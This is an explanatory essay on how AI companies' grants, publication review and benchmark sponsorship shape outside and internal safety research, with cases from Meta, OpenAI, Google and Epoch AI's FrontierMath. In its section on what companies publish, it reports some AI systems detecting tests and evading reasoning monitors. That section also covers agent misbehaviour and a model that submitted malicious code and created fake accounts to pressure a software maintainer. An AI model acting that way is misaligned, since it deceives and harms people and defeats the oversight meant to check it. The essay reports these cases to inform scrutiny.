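The Alignment Project comes closest to having outsiders choose the grantees. More than 800 teams applied in its first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the revised proposals, and 60 won grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence this process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support.

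That seems right for the first round, since OpenAI arrived after the vetting. Later rounds may be different. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote before OpenAI joined, allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon were already funders, so they had this option from the start, though this does not show that either used it.

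The fund's advisers include Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, later won one of the fund's 60 grants. Advisers may have no say over individual grants, in which case neither tie matters much. But if Kolter's position is a concern, Bengio's is at least as much of one, even though it involves no company.

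Google and Amazon give the researchers they fund considerable freedom. Many of their awards are unrestricted gifts to the university. Google sets no legal requirements for these gifts after selection and treats a researcher's plan for sharing data as a statement of intent. If an award depends on a particular Google product or method, recipients must normally release their software and models publicly. Amazon claims no intellectual property in the work and encourages publication, according to the University at Albany's *Amazon Research Awards*. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) notes that Amazon also assigns each winner an Amazon researcher to consult. A professor with an unrestricted gift can publish work that embarrasses the donor, though the donor might not choose that professor again.

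OpenAI's safeguards for the research on teenagers are weaker. OpenAI chooses the projects itself. Recipients must send it an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and later a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it, so in principle OpenAI could be the only one to see a discouraging study. It does not claim a right to block or edit papers, but it does not rule one out, and recipients may have to sign further terms. However, applicants must disclose industry funding, and one of the selection criteria is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favour AI companies. This criterion is sensible, though it would be more reassuring if outsiders applied it.

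### How a grant can steer without instructions

A funder has some influence before anyone applies, because it writes the call for proposals. Google's academic awards covered safety and security in 2025, but the 2026 calls were about quantum computing, according to Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026*. Other funding for safety remained, but a safety researcher who had counted on this scheme would have had to change topic or look elsewhere.

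A company can also write its own view of a problem into a call for proposals. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) reproduces the joint call on interacting agents, which lists three papers as its inspiration, the first by Google DeepMind. The risk that paper describes may well be serious, but outside researchers who want a share of the $10 million have a reason to start from the company's account of it.

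Thinking Machines Lab gives away the weights of some of its models, the numbers needed to run or alter them. Its grant call suggests research on making such models safer to release. That research is less likely to answer whether companies should release them at all. But the call also invites work on measuring and forecasting risk, which could lead researchers to a conclusion the company dislikes.

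In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe the same drift in ethics research. Researchers may end up asking how to use self-driving cars accountably rather than whether anyone needs them. The paper distinguishes this from "ethics-washing", in which a company uses a researcher's reputation to draw attention away from a problem. In one example, the rest of a project team ignores a doctoral student's ethical advice. The examples are anonymous or loosely based on real cases, so they illustrate how ethics-washing works but not how common it is.

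A funder can also influence research by choosing which proposals to support. OpenAI may prefer studies of teenagers that involve ChatGPT and can inform policy in the near or medium term, and it also considers how well a project complements its internal research. These criteria are defensible, since regulators want answers soon. But some effects on a teenager's development, harmful or beneficial, take years to appear, and a quick study could miss them, as the quick measure of heart drugs missed the deaths. OpenAI's call for proposals covers both how teenagers use AI and how companies design it, so the balance between the two depends on which proposals its panel picks.

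Mace AI, a small company, says it is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026). Because a doctorate takes several years, the student may still need funding when the company decides whether to renew. Nothing suggests that Mace AI would punish an unwelcome result, but a student in this position has an obvious reason to want the sponsor to stay happy.

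Donated equipment can create lasting dependence. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Marketplace that universities build courses and projects around donated virtual reality headsets and then have to keep acquiring them. Computing credits could have a similar effect if code and students' skills become tied to one company's system.

Researchers may also depend on companies for jobs. More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic Fellows joined Anthropic full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide. Those Fellows presumably wanted to make a good impression. Anthropic's priorities include how AI systems might deceive or disobey people, and it lists a Fellows' project on how one model can pass hidden bad behaviour to another. In this case, company money may steer researchers towards alarming findings. Those findings could be correct and important,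 but the same scrutiny applies to them.

Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to document, because a researcher who doesn't propose a critical study leaves no rejected application and may not think of this as a decision.

### Counting professors with company ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure company ties among academics. Abdalla and Abdalla used department websites to list computer science professors in permanent or tenure-track research posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' published CVs and web pages for records of money or jobs from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

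The study measured professors' ties to the companies in two ways. The narrower measure was whether a professor had ever won a grant or award from one of them. The broader one also included company funding for a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any past job, internship or consulting work for the companies.

| Professors | Ever won company funding, where known | Any tie ever, where known | Any tie ever, as a share of the whole group |
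|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| With at least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The most striking figure, 97%, is also among the least informative. It excludes 16 of the 49 professors with an ethics paper because their websites did not give enough information. The true share would be 65% if none of the 16 had a tie and 98% if all of them did. The figure also counts a summer internship during a doctorate the same as a large current grant, and it would include someone who worked at IBM in 1995 even if they had criticised technology companies ever since.

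The narrower measure is more useful, but it also covers a whole career. Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but they counted professors who had ever received money from Big Tech. They also defined AI ethics faculty broadly, including anyone with at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

Companies had funded 58% of the ethics group and 58% of AI professors in general. If companies had been singling out ethicists to win them over, the first figure would probably be higher. The simpler explanation is that technology companies fund a lot of AI professors, and some of those professors write about ethics. The funding could still be harmful, since the people judging the technology depended on the companies selling it. But it is little evidence of a campaign aimed at critics, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim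 to have proved that intention.

They also acknowledge that their figures do not describe academics in general, because all four universities are elite institutions, which attract more company money than most. They disclose that Mohamed Abdalla, one of the paper's two authors, had been an intern at Google and had funding from the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry. He therefore has an industry tie by the paper's own broad measure.

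Their most practical suggestion is that every researcher should post a complete funding history online. If the histories included dates and amounts, a later study could tell an old internship from a current grant.

### Munich and Harvard

In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would give the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an institute for AI ethics. Critics said Facebook, then in the middle of several scandals, was buying respectability. Facebook and the university replied that the institute would be independent. Herzog and colleagues mention a professor with a more modest concern about European technology ethics institutes in general, who told the New Statesman that company funding could well affect which questions they study. This can happen even at an institute that is free to publish whatever it likes. Only a comparison with similar centres that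 had no company money could show that it happened in Munich.

Joan Donovan studied misinformation at Harvard and had been working on the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Donovan lost her post in 2023 and later that year filed a whistleblower complaint accusing Harvard of yielding to Meta after the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative gave the university $500 million. Harvard and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative deny the accusation. Harvard said its rules required a faculty member to lead the project and that it could not find one.

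Nobody disputes the gift or Donovan's departure, but the order of events does not show that the gift caused the departure. Paul told Marketplace as fact that Meta had silenced Donovan, but proving this would take internal emails or testimony. The donor was Zuckerberg's philanthropy, not Meta, although a university official anxious to please one might not have distinguished sharply between them.

### The case for taking the money

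Safety research can be expensive. Anthropic allows about $15,000 a month for one Fellow's computing. At that rate, Google's largest safety award of $100,000 would cover less than seven months of computing and leave nothing for salaries. Testing how a released model answers questions costs very little, but training models to see how a dangerous behaviour develops costs much more.

In Canada, governments gave universities C$5.79 billion for research of all kinds in 2024, nearly five times the C$1.2 billion that private industry gave them, according to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But industry spent C$26.4 billion on research in total, most of it in-house, so academics run short of money when they try to keep up with companies' own research. Herzog and colleagues add that many governments are now cutting their funding for basic research.

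OpenAI gives another reason for paying outsiders. It says AI companies are well placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, but theoretical work and ideas that don't fit a company's plans may do better elsewhere. The first Alignment Project grants funded work of this second kind, and the recipients included economists and mathematicians. Without company money, the fund would have been smaller and some of those projects would probably not exist.

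Even Abdalla and Abdalla accept part of this case. They write that companies protect their systems as trade secrets, so academics who want to study those systems critically may have to accept a conflict of interest to get access. They would prefer laws that force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated researchers, and they want anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies. They object less to company money for purely technical problems. AI safety doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a technical study of whether a model deceives its users is also a judgment on the company that sells it.

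A pooled fund can reduce the conflict of interest by letting companies pay for research without choosing who gets the money. The Alignment Project would fully offer this protection only if the institute stopped companies from scoring applications by their own criteria.

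## Research inside the firms and control over publication

Researchers at AI companies normally need their employer's permission to publish, whereas a professor with a company grant can usually publish even an unwelcome result. The companies employ many of the people who know most about AI, and they hold user data and unreleased models that outsiders cannot study. They can therefore limit what the public learns about a risk without paying anyone outside the company.

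Evidence about such decisions comes from internal documents, named witnesses and anonymous sources. Documents are usually the strongest evidence, though they can mislead out of context. Readers can check a named witness's job and possible motives, but with an anonymous source they must trust the reporter. The best-documented cases concern Meta's social media and virtual reality products. Meta also builds AI models, but these cases do not establish how it treats research on those models, let alone how other AI companies treat research on theirs.

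### From question to publication

An internal study usually begins when a researcher proposes a question and a manager agrees to fund the work. The company can stop the study most easily at this point, because there is no result to hide yet. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents through discovery. A study that finds harm may then help prove that the company knew about it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against collecting the data at all.

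If the study goes ahead, lawyers or managers can narrow it. If a survey covers how often teenagers use a product, but not whether anyone on it has frightened them, it is unlikely to reveal much harassment. Reviewers can also tell researchers to discard data, restrict the report to a few colleagues or edit it. Some edits weaken a claim but make it more accurate, such as changing "causes" to "is associated with" when the study only found a correlation.

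A company decides separately whether to publish a study, and it can delay publication rather than refuse it. A paper held back for a year may appear after legislators have voted or after the company has replaced the product studied.

Contracts can keep researchers quiet after they leave, either through non-disclosure agreements, which protect confidential information, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism. From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. This became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign and told the news site Vox. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the terms. Vox obtained the agreements, but they do not show that any particular study went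 unpublished.

### Meta's research on children

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath about the company's research on virtual reality. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). Both said that Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen's leak in 2021. According to Sattizahn, lawyers and managers limited the topics, questions and methods before a study began. He said they watched the data as it came in, sometimes told researchers to erase it, and later changed findings in the reports or demanded their removal.

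Savage said that Meta assigned a lawyer to scrutinise all her work and told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing. She had also proposed a study, Project Horton, to find out the real ages of Meta's headset users. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but Meta later cancelled it without explanation. Savage believed that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close so many accounts that its usage figures would have dropped, which is a plausible motive for the cancellation but only an inference.

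Sattizahn described a study in Germany in which researchers learned that people had demanded sex acts and nude photos from children in virtual reality. He said Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence.

Meta disputes these allegations. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that they relied on selectively leaked documents and that there was never "any blanket prohibition" on research with young people, KMJ reported. Another spokesperson said that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues connected with its virtual reality division, including young people's safety, according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Sattizahn called this figure a "lie by avoidance". Both sides could have their facts right, since Meta could have approved the studies and still removed the worst findings from them.

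Meta has also said that any deletions protected minors' privacy. Privacy law can require a company to delete a child's personal details, but researchers can often remove the names and keep the finding.

This part of the case relies on named witnesses with first-hand knowledge. Meta had fired one of them, Sattizahn, but six researchers made similar allegations, according to SpaceDaily, so one person's grudge is not a good explanation. They also supplied documents, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites these exhibits to argue that Meta altered results to look more positive even in internal reports. However, several of Sattizahn's clearest answers were a single "yes" to a senator's leading question.

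Stronger evidence comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, describes four documents containing messages between Meta researchers in 2022 and 2023. In two, researchers relayed legal advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harms to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

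Attorney-client privilege normally keeps conversations with lawyers confidential, but it lapses if a client uses the advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams read the messages privately and found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so, though she said the court was not being asked to decide whether it actually had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Meta's statement could be true even if the messages are accurate, because a company can block a study or cut a passage from a report without destroying data.

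A federal judge in California was more cautious than Williams, deciding in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's highest court let Williams's order stand because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it overturned (Law360, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). That standard is demanding, so the decision does not mean the court agreed with Williams. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, had objected that Williams was expanding the exception.

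The judges disagreed about the law, and Meta did not dispute the truth of the four documents. The documents are therefore good evidence that researchers received such advice, although they contain the researchers' accounts of it, not the lawyers' own memos.

Companies can also keep research out of court by involving lawyers, if this makes messages about the research confidential. When a senator asked whether lawyers had taught researchers what wording to use for this purpose, Sattizahn and Savage agreed that they had. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its confidentiality claims for 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered, presumably as a joke, with "a/c priv", the shorthand for a document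 that a company is withholding under attorney-client privilege.

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook, in a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. According to a court filing by US school districts, Meta then ended the work without publishing it (Reuters, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

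Meta says the method was flawed because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and this expectation can affect their answers. According to Legal Reader, Stone said that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that they could not. The objection is serious because nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it. Meta does not seem to have invented this objection for the lawsuit, since, according to the filing, it internally blamed the "existing media narrative" at the time.

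Some Meta staff were not persuaded. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies keeping what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprinted the Reuters report containing these remarks in *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta's Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025). The remarks come from documents, but Meta's opponents selected them, and the full documents were not public at the time. Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about its weaknesses and let other researchers judge it.

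In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users about problematic use, meaning roughly use that they struggled to control. The plaintiffs say that 55% had mild problems and 3.1% had severe ones. Meta's published research gave an upper estimate of 3.1% for "problematic use", according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026). If the plaintiffs are right, a reader of the paper would have thought that about 3% of users had a problem, when the survey found at least a mild one in more than half.

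The published figure could still be accurate if the paper counted only severe problems, and a researcher might reasonably think mild ones did not deserve the label. But if the paper had included the larger number, readers could have decided that for themselves. Meta's general reply is that the lawsuits oversimplify the causes of poor mental health in young people.

### A trial that ended early

Several US states took Meta to trial in California in August 2026. In the first week, the judge rejected Meta's request to broadly bar a former researcher from testifying about its lawyers, but questioned whether the researcher's work was relevant to the case, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

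The states presented evidence that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" (Law360, *'News To Me'*; see also Bell 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If the states' account is right, the lawyers' review would have kept evidence from the person best placed to act on it and allowed executives to say truthfully that they had not seen the data.

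Meta settled less than ten days into the trial. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers, but denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The jury never reached a verdict, so the case produced no detailed findings like those Judge Kessler made against the tobacco companies.

At a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private. The analyst said the reaction to a famous leak showed how easily outsiders could misinterpret such research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Headlines can easily exaggerate the findings of internal studies, which are often quick and small. But Meta could reduce that risk by publishing its methods and data, which would also let other researchers correct bad headlines.

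A better argument for Meta is that lawsuits punish the companies that look for harm. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research, according to EPIC, a privacy group. A competitor that had never studied teenagers would have had fewer damaging documents to hand over. Laws that require companies to study certain harms and publish the results would remove some of the advantage of not looking.

Documents released in October 2026 show that Meta had set an internal goal to get other academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to poor mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The documents are evidence of what Meta wanted, but they do not show that Meta caused anyone to criticise Haidt, and many researchers doubted his evidence for their own reasons.

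### Google in 2020 and OpenAI since

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. A manager told researchers working on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Reuters relied on internal messages and interviews, including one on the record with Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist.

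Earlier that month Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, had left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google wanted the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the best known in its field, so the attempt to hold it back probably brought it more readers. These events are six years old and are weak evidence of how Google reviews papers now.

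The main allegation against OpenAI is that it became reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Wired reported this in December 2025, citing four anonymous sources, and beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the story. The sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September 2025. They said that Cunningham, in a parting message, described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm.

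OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist. Its spokesperson said the team also studies disruption caused by AI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). This does not fully answer the allegation, because a team can widen its scope and still avoid certain results. Wired also obtained a message to staff in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but also "build the solutions", because it puts AI into the world. This could be a call for useful research, but it could also delay bad news if researchers have to wait until somebody has a solution.

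For now, this case rests mainly on anonymous sources. Cunningham is named but declined to comment to Wired, so the account of the parting message is second-hand. The sources did not publicly identify a finished study that OpenAI had blocked. The team published a finding that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One favourable result is not evidence of bias, since it may be correct.

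Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very powerful AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that so many people reviewed the company's publications that it had become hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed his move to independent research. Meyer also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper was already public, so the rebuke could only discourage future papers.

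### Data and models that outsiders cannot see

A company can also shape the evidence by withholding data on how its product is used. Suppose a reporter finds 100 conversations from one month in which a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice. If teenagers had 10,000 conversations with it that month, this is a disaster. If they had a billion, the 100 may still matter a great deal, but they are a different kind of problem. Often only the company knows the total, so it can publish the figure when it is reassuring and otherwise cite privacy as a reason to withhold it.

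Sometimes the company has not collected the data either. Savage told senators that she could not say what percentage of children were harmed in virtual reality, because Meta had not let her do the research. She added that Meta says it has no record of large numbers of underage users, and that it has none because it avoided collecting the data. People who hear that there is no evidence of a problem may not realise that nobody has studied it.

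Outsiders can partly work around missing usage data, for example by surveying teenagers or asking volunteers to share their chat histories, but they have no such option with an unreleased AI model. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone else can test it, and the public version may have extra safeguards that hide how the underlying model behaves. Companies have good reasons for both practices, including the risk that criminals would misuse the model. But as a result, the company's own account is often the only one available when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

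This makes early access valuable, and a company can choose who gets it. When Brundage left OpenAI, it offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. Meyer reported that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might "compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Nothing suggests that OpenAI attached conditions, but early access can make a researcher as dependent on a company as a grant can.

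Meta's settlement includes an independent auditor to monitor compliance and a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. The foundation will probably need Meta's own usage data to learn much beyond what surveys can show.

### What companies publish against their own interest

AI companies also publish a good deal that makes them look bad. Most major releases come with a system card, which describes the company's tests of a new model, including failures. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). These results are awkward for OpenAI because they make its other safety tests harder to trust.

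By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October 2026).

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and said that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published its own investigation, so Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident secret, but it chose this harsh description when it could have blamed the artificial conditions of the test.

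These disclosures are evidence that AI companies do not hide every unwelcome result. Each reported failure probably happened, and other researchers can look for the same behaviour in other models. The disclosures differ from the allegations against Meta and OpenAI, which mostly concern harm to users and to the economy. A company may find it easier to admit that a model misbehaved in a test than that its product hurt customers, but these few cases cannot establish a pattern.

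Readers cannot tell from the disclosures what the companies left out. OpenAI's list of 19 cases would look the same whether there were 20 cases in total or 500. Philip Morris published four passive-smoking studies, and their readers likewise had no way of knowing about the other 102. System cards have a similar limit, because the company decides which tests to run and which results to include.

An outside auditor could compare the published cases with a company's complete internal records and report how many are missing. The audit would still miss some failures, because the records would include only those that somebody had looked for and written down.

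## Benchmarks and outside safety testers

Outsiders can test a released model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. Many use benchmarks, which are expensive to build if experts have to write questions that no model has seen. AI companies have the money and care a great deal about the scores, so they sometimes pay for benchmarks that will be used to test their own models.

### How a paid-for benchmark works

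The sponsor and the benchmark's developer first agree on what to measure. This choice can help a company even if every question is fair. A company whose models are improving at mathematics benefits from a famous mathematics test, and has less reason to pay for a test of how often its chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice. If companies mostly pay for tests of ability, the public will hear more about what AI can do than about the harm it causes. It is harder to predict how this affects fears about AI, since a score that impresses a customer may alarm someone who worries about catastrophic risk.

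Experts then write the questions, and the format affects what a score means. On FrontierMath, a computer checks the final answer, often a whole number, but not the reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone found that a model had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, was worse at competition problems requiring proofs than the post's author had been in ninth grade, even though it scored 32% on FrontierMath using software tools.

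A contract settles who owns a benchmark's questions and who may see them. A company that has the questions can test every version of a model on them. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a one-in-four chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test. They will score 25% on average, but the best will score about 32% by luck. The company could announce that score without having trained the model on any of the questions, and competitors who cannot see the questions can't do the same.

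A hold-out set, meaning questions or answers that the model's developer cannot see, helps detect a more serious problem, which is that the model has learned the answers. Suppose the developer has the answers to 80 of the 100 questions. If its model solves 60% of those but only 20% of the rest, it has probably learned some of the answers. Similar rates would be reassuring, though with only 20 hidden questions a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

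Finally, the company announces its score, and it can choose the date, how much computing power the model uses and which competitors to include. In September 2026 OpenAI sent reporters a draft launch post that gave its Astra model 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, but the published post said 99.99%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) also found that one of the post's scores for Fable 5.1, a competing model from Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% the next day, so the competitor looked much weaker to some readers than to others. OpenAI said that it always verified results before publication and that changes between drafts were normal. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 had independently measured 99.9% for Astra with an especially powerful setup, so the changes do not show that OpenAI inflated its own result.

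### FrontierMath and the secret sponsor

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

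Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before launching o3. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not mention in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to solutions.

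Those terms became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Many had apparently thought that only Epoch would use their work. The contract explains part of this silence, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it was allowed to tell contributors an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part, or asked for different terms, if they had known.

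Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot easily check a verbal promise, and a company could keep this one while still using the problems to choose between versions of a model. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). When that article was published, OpenAI had not told Meyer whether it had used its access in training o3. An OpenAI employee later denied that the company had used the data to guide o3's development at all.

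At the time of the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI could check the score on problems the company had not seen. Besiroglu described a hold-out set that would allow this, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

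In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap is less damning than it looks because the two tests differed in several ways. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) explains that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that OpenAI also used 180 problems where Epoch used 290, and may have given the model more computing power or better software tools.

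Computing power can make a large difference to scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the preview version of o3 scored 76% on a different reasoning test with limited computing and 88% without the limit. So OpenAI could have reached 25% without cheating, by using a version and settings that its customers never got, though that would still have given people an inflated idea of the product.

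Hold-out problems give better evidence, though only about later models. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards. OpenAI can see all the private problems in Tiers 1–3 but not all the solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch keeps both the hold-out problems and their solutions to itself. The scores below come from Epoch's report on GPT-5.2 Pro and from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

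| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the hold-out set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the hidden ones. On Tier 4 they did worse, perhaps because the hidden problems happened to be easier. On Tiers 1–3 they did better, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Epoch concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting, meaning that GPT-5.2 Pro did not seem to have learned the particular problems OpenAI could see. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's conduct in general, but it does not rule out over-fitting in o3, which OpenAI announced about a year earlier.

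The disclosure was late, as Epoch admits, but no one has proven that the score was rigged. Even if OpenAI had cheated, it would have misled people about o3's mathematical ability, and only indirectly about its safety.

The benchmark also contained many faulty problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). All the scores above come from the faulty version. Disclosing the sponsor would not have fixed these errors, though an undisclosed sponsor is still a good reason to distrust a benchmark.

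### Has Epoch kept its promise?

After the controversy, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information unprompted. It has largely kept its promise to publish. In its reports on new OpenAI models, Epoch states how many problems and solutions OpenAI can see, and it names OpenAI as the funder on its results pages. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice beside a chart for general readers. Only Epoch and its contributors can confirm whether contributors now get the information before they take part.

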